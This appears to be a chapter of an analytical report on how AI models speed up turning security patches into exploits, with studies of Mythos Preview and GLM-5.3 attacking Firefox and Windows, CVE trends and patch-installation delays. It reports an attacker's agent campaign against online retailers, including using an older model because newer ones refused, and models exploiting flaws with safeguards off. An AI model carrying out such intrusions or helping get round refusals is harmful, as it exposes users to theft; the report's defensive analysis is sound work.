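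In the earlier example, Stenberg's test would take years to show an effect. One year after search becomes ten times as productive, 85% of newly found flaws still date from before the change, and older flaws remain the majority for about 2.4 years. Stenberg's chart would change even more slowly because it averages the ages of all the flaws ever reported in curl. The number of fixes should change sooner, but it rises before it falls, as he suspected. His April figures are therefore what one would expect early on, whether or not curl's flaws are running out.

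In *The pressure* (2026), published in May, Stenberg recalled that Claude Mythos had found only one low-severity problem in its first scan of curl. He credited decades of careful work but said that the program still had security problems. In October, according to his *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the project brought forward a release to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one significant flaw. Unless curl's programmers had introduced all 22 since the spring, the model's first scan had missed some of them.

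## How quickly can a fix be turned into an attack, and how slowly is it installed?

A software maker that fixes a flaw has to publish the fix, and attackers can study it. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in April 2026 made Firefox safer for users who updated, but each was also a possible lead for attacking those who hadn't. Software makers that use AI to find and fix more flaws will publish more of these leads.

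### Why a patch gives the flaw away

Someone looking for an unknown flaw in a large program may search millions of lines of code and find nothing. A patch narrows the search to the lines the maker changed. For example, if a program copied messages without checking their length, the patch adds a check. Anyone who compares the two versions can see which part of the program handles those messages and which messages it now rejects. A patch is a far more detailed hint than the remark that led Chainguard's team to the PHP flaws in one night.

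Even with a patch to study, an attacker still has to work out how to reach the faulty code from outside and how to get past the program's other defences, which used to take specialists weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks.

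Some fixes become public before users can install them. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix appears in the source code days or weeks before users receive it. Mozilla describes it as an ordinary improvement to hide its purpose, according to the German IT site KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Microsoft keeps the Windows source code secret, so outsiders first see a fix when the update ships, and only in compiled form, which is much harder to read. Windows users can therefore install a fix as soon as attackers can start studying it, while Firefox users may have to wait.

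### Anthropic's N-day study

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues reported how much of an exploit writer's work Anthropic's models could do alone, with the company's safeguards switched off. They started with 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, because browser attacks most often begin there. For each flaw, a model received the lines Mozilla had changed, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. The researchers removed Mozilla's test for the fix, since such a test can show how to trigger the flaw.

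The models first had to find an input that crashed the old engine but not the new one, which shows that the crash comes from the right flaw. Six models each had three attempts per flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on two of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. When three of the models had 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one.

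The models then had to turn a crash into control of the engine and prove it by reading a secret from a file the engine should not be able to reach. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. If Mythos Preview had started when Mozilla published the fix for the first of these flaws, it would have finished almost 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired Firefox 148. Across all 18 fixes, users waited a median of 19 days for a release.

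The researchers repeated the test on 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, which Microsoft disclosed after the models' training data cutoffs. Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The models had only what an attacker could have obtained on the day of the patch: the old and new compiled programs, Microsoft's short advisory, and the output of standard tools that partly reconstruct source code.

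Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws in under six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. It then built eight full privilege escalations, which give an ordinary user complete control of the machine, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). No other model completed one, though Opus 4.8 came close several times. OpenAI's later Linux search cost less, about $1,280 per flaw including discovery, but it used a newer model that could read the source code.

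Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the lowest category. Administrators who use these ratings to decide what to install first could therefore leave dangerous flaws until last. After Microsoft's record batch of patches in July, a specialist quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) complained that the ratings are "centered around humans, not AI tools".

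### What a laboratory exploit lacks

None of these 16 exploits would have been enough for an attack. In the Firefox test, the models attacked the engine running on its own. In the full browser, an attacker who had taken over the engine would still have to escape the sandbox that confines it. The Windows exploits only work for someone who already has an account on the machine, for example through a stolen password. Xiao and colleagues add that real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

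The researchers also did some of the attacker's work in advance by telling the models which changes were security fixes. Someone watching Firefox's public code has to pick these out from many routine changes. The researchers built the test systems too, so their conclusion that a lone operator needs "no specialized expertise" depends on somebody having already built a similar set-up. Mythos Preview failed to build exploits for ten of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, but one success in a month's patches could be enough for an attacker.

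### GLM-5.3 against six versions of Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study Epoch AI published in October, came closer to a real attack. It used GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that had nearly matched Mythos Preview on browser exploits. The researchers imitated an unsophisticated hacker. They gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on that version's release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, then gave it no further help. The model had to recognise which code changes were security fixes, choose which flaws to use, and build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

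GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in model use. In total, the team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary experiments and the offline environment in which the attacks ran. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay some of these costs too, but only once.

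The attacks on the most recent versions were partly zero-day attacks. A flaw from the patch gap let GLM-5.3 read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model got past them with a second flaw that nobody had published. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 found this second flaw again in every attempt, which is some evidence that repeated runs of one model find the same flaws, at least when trying to get past the same obstacle. Anyone else who pointed GLM-5.3 at Firefox that month would probably have found the second flaw too.

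Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make further attacks of this kind harder. During the test period, users who had installed every available update were still vulnerable because Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them.

None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the study, including Z.ai itself, refused a request or intervened. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

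The team also spent around $100,000 on Chrome, but the same approach failed. That fits the exploit veteran's expectation that Chrome's layers of defence will keep exploits difficult. Ament and colleagues call the result weak evidence because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. They also haven't tested whether open-weight models can do what Mythos Preview did with Windows, whose source code is secret.

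Mozilla now ships its smaller Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Chrome also updates weekly. A week is still much longer than the 12 hours GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and publishing fixes at different times for flaws that an attacker could combine.

### How long installation takes

Firefox downloads its updates in the background, and the user only has to restart the browser. Companies that run thousands of Windows computers have to be more careful, because a faulty update could crash all of their machines at once. Their staff often test updates first, and many updates require downtime.

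Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, updates machines in groups called rings. In the default schedule in Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch groups policies*, a test ring gets a security update immediately, and the other rings get it one, five, nine and ten days later. Machines then have up to five days to install it before Windows forces them to. The last two rings reach their deadlines on days 14 and 13, respectively.

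Xiao and colleagues describe a faster schedule, in which 90% of a company's machines have been offered the update after seven days and a forced restart follows on day 11. They write that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any machine received the update. Under Microsoft's defaults, that is true for every ring except the test ring, which gets updates without delay.

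Restarts are a large part of the delay. Microsoft can now install many Windows security updates without one, which it calls hotpatching, and its Autopatch service has done this by default since May 2026. *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, 2026) compares hotpatches with ordinary updates at four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 machines each. Ordinary updates took six, 19, 25 and 27 days to reach the companies' targets. Hotpatches took three days at the first company, seven at the second and 13 or 14 at the other two. Microsoft chose the companies, all of which already used a managed service, so most organisations are probably slower. Some updates still need a restart. Microsoft warned customers that the September 2026 update would, because it changed parts of Windows that cannot be replaced while the system is running.

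Verizon's annual report on data breaches covers far more organisations and tracks how they deal with flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been exploited. These are among the most urgent flaws to fix. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. Exploiting a flaw overtook using stolen passwords as the most common way in, accounting for 31% of breaches, up from 20%.

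Verizon's data cover November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). That surge therefore can't explain these figures, and organisations were already falling behind when most exploits still took an expert to write.

The security company Qualys, which supplied records for Verizon's report, attributes the decline to the amount of work. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts one case for each CISA-listed flaw on each affected machine. The total rose from 68.7 million in the first year of the data to 527.3 million four years later. Organisations closed more cases than ever, but 35% were still open 28 days after CISA had listed the flaw, compared with 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of being closed soon. Abbasi concludes that extra staff and tools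 will not be enough and that organisations need automated repair. Qualys sells security software and benefits from that conclusion, but the counts don't depend on it.

Qualys also gives a median repair time of nine days, compared with Verizon's 43, probably because Qualys counts machines one at a time, while Verizon waits until an organisation has fixed a flaw everywhere. A company that updates 990 of its 1,000 computers in the first week and the other ten in the seventh would have a short repair time by Qualys's measure but a long one by Verizon's.

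Faster releases add to this workload. Adobe now publishes security updates twice a month, and Cisco, Mozilla and Oracle are also releasing them more often, according to an executive at the software company Ivanti quoted by Krebs on Security. Google's patches in June 2026 contained more than 900 fixes. Frequent releases help people whose software updates itself. A company that tests each update by hand can get fixes sooner but has more of them waiting to be installed.

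*Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019) followed 28,000 companies for almost three years and found that companies took more than six months to patch 90% of their computers, a figure that Lbath and colleagues cite. Companies updated their server software even more slowly than the programs on their employees' computers.

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) tracked fixes for 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, such as browsers and document readers, on 8.4 million computers. Programs that updated themselves had significantly shorter median times to patch. Even so, when an exploit for a flaw came out, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the fix. The study also found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The fixes for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and up to 118 days apart, so the patch for one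 program could expose people who used the other.

### Fixes that fail

Installing a patch ends the exposure only if the patch works. Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) examined 4,080 fixes in open-source software and found that about 7% did not fully remove the flaw. Nearly 5% did some damage to the program, which is one reason companies test updates before installing them.

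An incomplete fix can be worse than a late one, because it shows attackers where to look while owners who have installed it believe they are safe. Once the maker notices the mistake, it has to publish a second fix, which everyone then has to install. AI models could help makers check whether a fix covers every variant of a flaw, but they could also help attackers find the variants it missed. Pressure to ship within days would leave less time for checking, so a larger share of fixes could fail unless testing also speeds up.

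### One flaw in two products

Suppose two products share a flaw in open-source code. One is a browser that updates itself, and the other is a business program that a company's staff update by hand. The code's maker publishes a fix on day 0, and both products include it in a release on day 19, the median wait for the Firefox fixes that Anthropic studied. The browser installs its update a day later. The company takes 43 days, the median Verizon reported, so the business program stays vulnerable until day 62.

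The table shows how many days each product is open to attack by someone who already has a working exploit. The 22-day figure is the median time that the human exploit writers in the RAND study needed, and the 12-hour figure is the time GLM-5.3 took in its fastest attempt.

| Product and schedule | Exploit ready in 22 days | Exploit ready in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, released on day 19 | 0 days | 19.5 days |
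| Browser, released on day 7 | 0 days | 7.5 days |
| Business program, released on day 19, installed 43 days later | 40 days | 61.5 days |
| Business program, released on day 7, installed 43 days later | 28 days | 49.5 days |
| Business program, released on day 19, installed 14 days later | 11 days | 32.5 days |

A human exploit writer would finish two days after the browser's users had received the fix, but the model's faster exploit leaves them exposed for almost three weeks. They spend nearly all of that time waiting for a release they cannot speed up. A weekly release schedule removes more than 60% of that time.

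The business program was exposed even to a human exploit writer. The model adds about three weeks to that exposure, but the company's 43-day delay in installing the update still accounts for 70% of the total. Releasing the update 12 days earlier would shorten the exposure by 12 days, while installing it within two weeks, as Autopatch's default schedule does, would shorten it by 29. Cutting the time needed to write an exploit from 12 hours to one would hardly matter for either product, because the defenders' delays are so much longer.

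If 7% of fixes fail and the whole sequence has to start again, the business program's average exposure to the faster exploit rises by at least four days, not counting the time before anyone notices that the first fix failed.

Attacks are possible on these days but may not happen. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in public records in the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack. The timeline also follows only one company with a median delay, and slower machines can matter more than the typical one. Suppose a company updates 910 of its 1,000 machines after an average of 20 days, while the other 90, matching Qualys's 9%, stay unpatched for a year. Those 90 machines account for 64% of the total days of exposure. Halving the wait for the 910 would cut the total by 18%, while updating the 90 within 60 days would cut it by 54%.

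## What changed in the vulnerability records of 2026?

In laboratory tests, models turned public fixes into exploits within hours. If attackers were doing this on a large scale, it should show up in the public records of disclosed and exploited flaws. Lbath and colleagues examined ten years of those records, including more than 300,000 CVE records and a sample of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. Far more flaws became public in 2026 than the year before, but software makers took about as long as before to fix them, and attackers took about as long to start using them.

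### More flaws, and older ones

From January to October 2026, the CVE list gained 89,749 records, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October, so the surge had not yet peaked, though some practitioners expect it to be temporary. Six of the organisations that issue CVE numbers accounted for two-thirds of the increase: GitHub, the security firm VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

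In 2026, software makers published 2.8 times as many vulnerability records about their own products as in 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, that number never grew more than 1.3-fold in a year. Third parties, such as bug bounty programs, published 1.6 times as many records as in 2025. Makers already had access to their own code, so better search tools are the most likely explanation for the increase in their records. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have benefited most from AI so far.

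The records are poor evidence of how much of the increase is due to AI, because few of them name the tool that found the flaw. In the first ten months of 2026, 2,290 records named an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in all of 2025. That is less than 5% of the total increase, but AI's true share must be higher.

Issuers also rated 56% of the records from July to October 2026 as high or critical, up from 46% in 2025. Among a fixed set of issuers, that share had already been rising by about four percentage points a year since 2023, so only part of the increase is new. Records that named an AI system were about as likely to be rated high or critical as other records from the same issuers.

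In 2026, software makers and researchers reported 6 to 11 times as many serious flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025. Much of that rise followed the growth in all records, but old flaws' share of the total also rose by six to nine percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of the others, so the finding covers a small part of all software. In the code they could date, they saw no sign that old flaws were running out.

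Many of the people finding flaws in 2026 were new. About 43% of that year's records credit a finder, with 10,326 different finders in total, up from 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, a share that had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it reached 51%. Someone who starts using a new name counts as a new finder, but that was equally true in earlier years, so it can't explain the reversal. A more likely cause is that a newcomer with a good AI model can now find flaws that used to require years of practice.

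### Which reports makers fix

Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and gives them 120 days to publish a fix. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's developers fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, slightly faster than before, and in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

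These medians are less reassuring than they look. They count only flaws that makers eventually fixed, which is the same mistake as averaging only the BUSBY exploits that had become public. None of the sampled advisories credited an AI system, so the sample may miss the reports that are causing the strain. Makers also seem to time their fixes to the deadline, which would keep the median just under 120 days even if their workload grew. In the latest quarter the median was 148 days, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

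The share of reports that makers fix at all varies much more. The table groups programs by how their reports reach the code's maintainers.

| Program | How reports arrive | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects | Built into the maintainers' own work | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Curated | 87 | 94% |
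| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW, to bug bounty programs | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers had fixed 58% to 94% of the curated reports but only 5% to 26% of those that arrived in bulk. The low rate for bulk reports predates AI bug-finding, since the syzbot figure covers 2019 to 2023. The programs also differ in the severity and validity of their reports, and in how long maintainers have had to act. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures cover fixes made within 90 days, whereas the Anthropic and Patch the Planet figures date from early November 2026 and include recent reports. The table therefore can't prove that careful selection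 gets flaws fixed, though timing alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Patch the Planet and Anthropic together had about 6,000 reports that maintainers had not yet fixed. The earlier arithmetic predicted this kind of backlog, although some of the 6,000 are surely invalid or trivial.

### Firms that had Mythos Preview first

The rise in records could have causes other than AI, such as changes in how organisations issue CVE numbers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a paper by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, comes closer to isolating AI's effect by comparing firms that had access to Claude Mythos Preview with firms that could not get it.

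Mosk studied Project Glasswing's 12 launch partners, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its models since September 2025. His method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more disclosures changed in one group than in the other. It assumes that disclosures by both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. The two groups' disclosures had followed roughly similar trends in the months before the Glasswing firms got access. When he repeated the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier, he found no effect, as expected.

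Firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled, almost as large a rise as for flaws that a crash or a test input can confirm. This is some of the best evidence so far that AI search also finds logic flaws.

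Most of the extra flaws appear to be new discoveries. Credited finds by the firms' own teams rose from about four per firm each month to 32, while outsiders' finds tripled. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. If the firms had been clearing out old reports, they would have published flaws that had waited a long time.

The 120% figure depends on which firms are used for comparison. The Chinese firms are much smaller, publish under stricter state rules and had no access to any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from that release, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell to about 60%. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, the rise was about 40% by the end of May, with a wide margin of error. That comparison stops in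 May because Anthropic extended access to about 150 unnamed organisations in June. Oracle's monthly count then rose from about 28 flaws to more than 700.

Outside researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other makers' code outside China. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. If the rest of the decline is real, people are paying more attention than before to software that nobody has searched with a frontier model.

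### How a falling share can mislead

Mosk also found that, before the launch, attackers were already using about 1.2% of the Glasswing firms' flaws on the day they became public. That share then fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the 26 large firms. The number of exploited flaws did not measurably change, so the drop in share does not show that the model found flaws before attackers could use them.

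The share of disclosed flaws that attackers were already using could have fallen solely because the firms disclosed more flaws. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers were already using about four of them, or 1.1%. Afterwards, the firms disclosed about 1,500 a month. If attackers were still using four of them, the share would fall to 0.3%, a drop of about 75%.

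This happens because flaws come to light in different ways. Software makers often learn of a zero-day when someone notices an attack, whereas a flaw found by scanning code usually has no known attacks. Adding a thousand flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the share under attack almost automatically. Mosk adjusted for the type and severity of each flaw but could not adjust for how people found it.

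If the model were taking flaws away from attackers, the number of zero-days in these firms' products should fall, but the data are too thin to tell whether it has. This comparison has about four zero-days a month and only two months of disclosures after the launch, so the margin of error runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 80%. Before the launch, attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used in those two months, so any effect should come later.

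The extra flaws looked about as dangerous as earlier ones on a widely used scoring system that predicts whether attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. People published exploit code for about two-thirds more of the Glasswing firms' flaws than before, roughly in line with the growth in disclosures. But attackers apparently did not use more of the published exploits. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws with the best expected return. If so, a shortage of exploits was not holding them back, and cheaper exploits may take some time to produce more attacks.

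### Are attackers getting faster?

Two of the most-quoted measures of attackers' speed seem to contradict each other. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from the security firm Mandiant, estimated that the average time to exploit a flaw was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that the average attack began a week before the patch. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By contrast, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had used 23.4% of newly exploited flaws by the day those flaws were published, down from 28.9% in 2025. The share was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so it shows no trend over the three years.

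| Measure | The clock starts when | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's mean time to exploit | the maker releases the patch | those Mandiant saw exploited, excluding products past the end of support | 63 days in 2018, -1 in 2024, -7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck's share exploited by publication day | the CVE record appears | all flaws with first evidence of attack that year, however old | 23.6% in 2024, 28.9% in 2025, 23.4% in early 2026 |
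| VulnCheck's median time to known exploitation | the CVE record appears | the same | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues' median time to listing by CISA | the CVE record appears | those CISA listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |

Mandiant's figure is a mean, so a few very early attacks can lower it substantially. If attackers exploit three flaws ten days before the patch and seven flaws ten days after it, the mean is plus four days. If the first three attacks had begun 50 days before the patch, the mean would be minus eight, although the share of flaws attacked before the patch would still be 30%. Kutscher describes espionage groups that hide in routers and similar devices for nearly 400 days, and investigators who trace such a break-in back to its start may lower the mean.

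The two firms also count different flaws. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that Mandiant tracked 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023, of which 97 (70%) were zero-days. VulnCheck's list also includes flaws that were already years old when evidence of an attack first appeared, and a third of its entries in early 2026 were in website software such as WordPress plugins. Its share of flaws attacked by publication day is therefore lower.

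Neither measure shows that AI has sped up attacks. Mandiant's mean fell from 63 days to five between 2018 and 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, and its latest value covers 2025. The number of zero-days that attackers used has not grown since 2023 either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

Some figures suggest faster attacks. Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The drop in VulnCheck's median from 120 days to 80 is partly due to fewer very old flaws entering its list, but VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also shows a rise in the share of flaws first attacked between one and 31 days after publication, from 9% (80 of 884) in 2025 to 15% (75 of 495) in the first half of 2026. AI-written exploits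 for N-days would appear first in this period. The rise is too large to be chance, though it could reflect changes in who reports attacks. When same-day attacks are included, the share within 31 days was about 38% in 2025 and 39% in early 2026.

### Why there was no visible wave of attacks

*Defenders absorbed the surge.* On this reading, software makers fixed many more flaws without slowing down, and users were no worse off. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms fixed Zero Day Initiative reports as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still shipped fixes for these firms' flaws in a median of one day. But this evidence again covers only flaws that were publicly disclosed. The firms disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious ones that Glasswing partners found in the first month. The firms may have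 kept up by leaving most findings in a queue.

*Attackers have not scaled up yet.* They do use AI agents, but no source yet attributes a measurable share of break-ins to these agents. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from November 2025 on an espionage campaign run with AI, and a September 2026 post by the firm Gambit Security, whose title describes autonomous agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers at $25 a target. They also note that other labs, including Anthropic and Meta, reported similar events after the July break-ins by OpenAI's test agents. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, judged that AI mostly added to attackers' established methods in the first half of 2026. Kutscher likewise does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

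Attackers do not seem to target flaws found with AI more often than other flaws. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI and confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), which is close to the rate for all flaws that half-year. Only one of the 126 Glasswing findings with published CVE records had been attacked. Most of this evidence predates the spread of strong open-weight models. VulnCheck's data end in June, and the CISA measure covers flaws published up to mid-July, about six weeks before attackers could download GLM-5.3.

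Catalogues of exploited flaws miss some attacks. CISA concentrates on threats to US government networks, and its list is much shorter than VulnCheck's. In early 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against the deliberately vulnerable computers it runs to detect attacks. CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws. Even VulnCheck's catalogue depends on someone noticing an attack and reporting it, and small organisations with little monitoring are the least likely to do so.

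The catalogues are also slow to reveal secret attacks. Bilge and Dumitras found that these attacks took an average of 312 days to come to light. At that rate, an attack that began on 7 April 2026, when Project Glasswing launched, would come to light in February 2027.

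## What does secrecy still protect?

Public records contain little about attacks on neglected systems, which Ptacek and Chlipala considered safe because attacking them was not worth an expert's time. Because their argument depends on cost, a simple calculation can show how far cheap AI search undermines it.

### When a target is worth searching

Let C be the cost of searching a target and writing an exploit, and p the chance of success. A successful break-in earns the attacker V, minus a cost D for turning access into money, for example by selling stolen card numbers or negotiating a ransom. The attacker should go ahead if

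p × (V - D) > C, or equivalently V > D + C/p

For an expert, C is about $30,000, Ablon and Bogart's estimate of the labour behind a typical exploit. If half of such searches succeed and D is $2,000, a target must be worth more than $62,000 to justify the attack. A popular product is worth far more than that because one exploit works against all its users, whereas an exploit for a small firm's custom website works against only that firm.

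The best evidence of what an agent costs comes from a real campaign. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, describes how the security firm Gambit recovered an attacker's server and reconstructed attacks on hundreds of online retailers since July 2026. The attacker ran three open-source agent tools. Two used open-weight models, one to search for flaws and the other to carry out attacks. The third managed the campaign using Claude Opus 4.6, because newer models had refused its requests.

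In one attack, the agent found that a login form passed whatever a visitor typed in the email field to the site's database. It used this to read the one-time codes that protected administrators' accounts, and logged in as an administrator. It then uploaded a program through a field meant for images and took full control of the machine. An expert would have recognised each mistake, but few experts would have spent days looking for them in one shop's website.

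The $25 is the average cost of 101 completed scans, which ranged from $3.13 to $79.31 each. A scan may find nothing, so a break-in costs more. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Based on Sela's spending figures, model use cost about $500 a day at that time, or roughly $110 per compromised company. Over the whole campaign, the attacker typed 1,951 prompts into the managing tool. If each prompt took a minute, that labour would cost about $2,400 at BUSBY's salary, on top of the $12,000 to $18,000 that Sela estimates for model use.

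Gambit sells security services and relied partly on the agents' logs, though it checked many of their claims against stolen data and altered websites. Some of the 27 break-ins probably earned nothing. The 600,000 stolen card records came from two companies, so the attacker needed many cheap attempts to find the few that made money.

The table applies the formula to four invented targets, using $62,000 for the expert's costs and $2,110 for the agent's. Both figures include D.

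| Target | A working attack earns | Expert's profit | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product with 10,000 users to rob | $1,000,000 | $938,000 | $997,890 |
| A discontinued router still in 400 offices | $20,000 | -$42,000 | $17,890 |
| One shop's custom website | $5,000 | -$57,000 | $2,890 |
| A sports club's booking page | $500 | -$61,500 | -$1,610 |

The agent's cost figure is for weak websites, and a well-defended product would cost far more to break. Anthropic spent almost $20,000 searching OpenBSD. But targets like those in the two middle rows, which obscurity used to protect, are now worth attacking.

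The number of such targets depends on how their values are distributed. Suppose the number worth at least a given amount is inversely proportional to that amount, so that ten times as many are worth at least $1,000 as are worth at least $10,000. Lowering the minimum worthwhile value from $62,000 to $2,110 would then give attackers about 29 times as many targets. Making search another ten times cheaper would add only about 5%, because D now makes up nearly all of the cost. The sports club is safe as long as the work of robbing it costs more than the theft brings in, and an AI agent that could also sell the cards or negotiate the ransom would remove that protection too.

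Obscurity can also end suddenly for a whole class of products. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* describes the processors that banks use to protect the PINs of cash cards. These products were vulnerable for some 20 years, but hardly anyone outside the payment industry paid attention to them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

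### Does openness help attackers or defenders?

The late Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, proved in 2002 that under ideal conditions it makes no difference whether outsiders can read a program's source code. He started from the observation that testers find the easiest flaws first. After t hours of testing and fixing, the chance of hitting another flaw in the next hour is about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was initially. This holds when flaws vary widely in difficulty, as in the earlier fuzzing example with five flaws at each level of rarity.

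Suppose K is 10 and testers have spent 10,000 hours, so an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw in the next hour. Now suppose the source code is hidden, which makes every flaw five times as hard to find. The same 10,000 hours of testing achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with the code, so more of the easy flaws remain. An attacker with the source would then have a 1 in 200 chance per hour. Without it, the attacker works a fifth as fast, and the chance is again 1 in 1,000 because hiding the code hinders the testers exactly as much as the attacker.

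In practice, the maker of a closed program can read the source while everyone else cannot. Anderson thought this mattered little, since tens of thousands of outsiders trying the product soon outweigh a few dozen paid testers. Cheap search changes that balance because the maker can afford many more hours of it. If the maker searches for M hours with the source, outsiders test for O hours without it, and hiding the code makes flaws h times as hard to find, then an attacker's chance per hour of finding a flaw is K/(hM + O), compared with K/(M + O) for an open program.

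With h at 5 and 100 hours of outside testing for each hour the maker spends, closing the code makes the attacker's job only 4% harder. If the maker's agents match the outsiders hour for hour, closing the code makes the job three times as hard, and if they do a hundred times as much testing as the outsiders, almost five times. A maker that searches its own code heavily therefore gains more from keeping it closed than Anderson expected. If the maker does no searching, closing the code gains it nothing, and if that also drives away half of the outside testers, the attacker's chance of success doubles.

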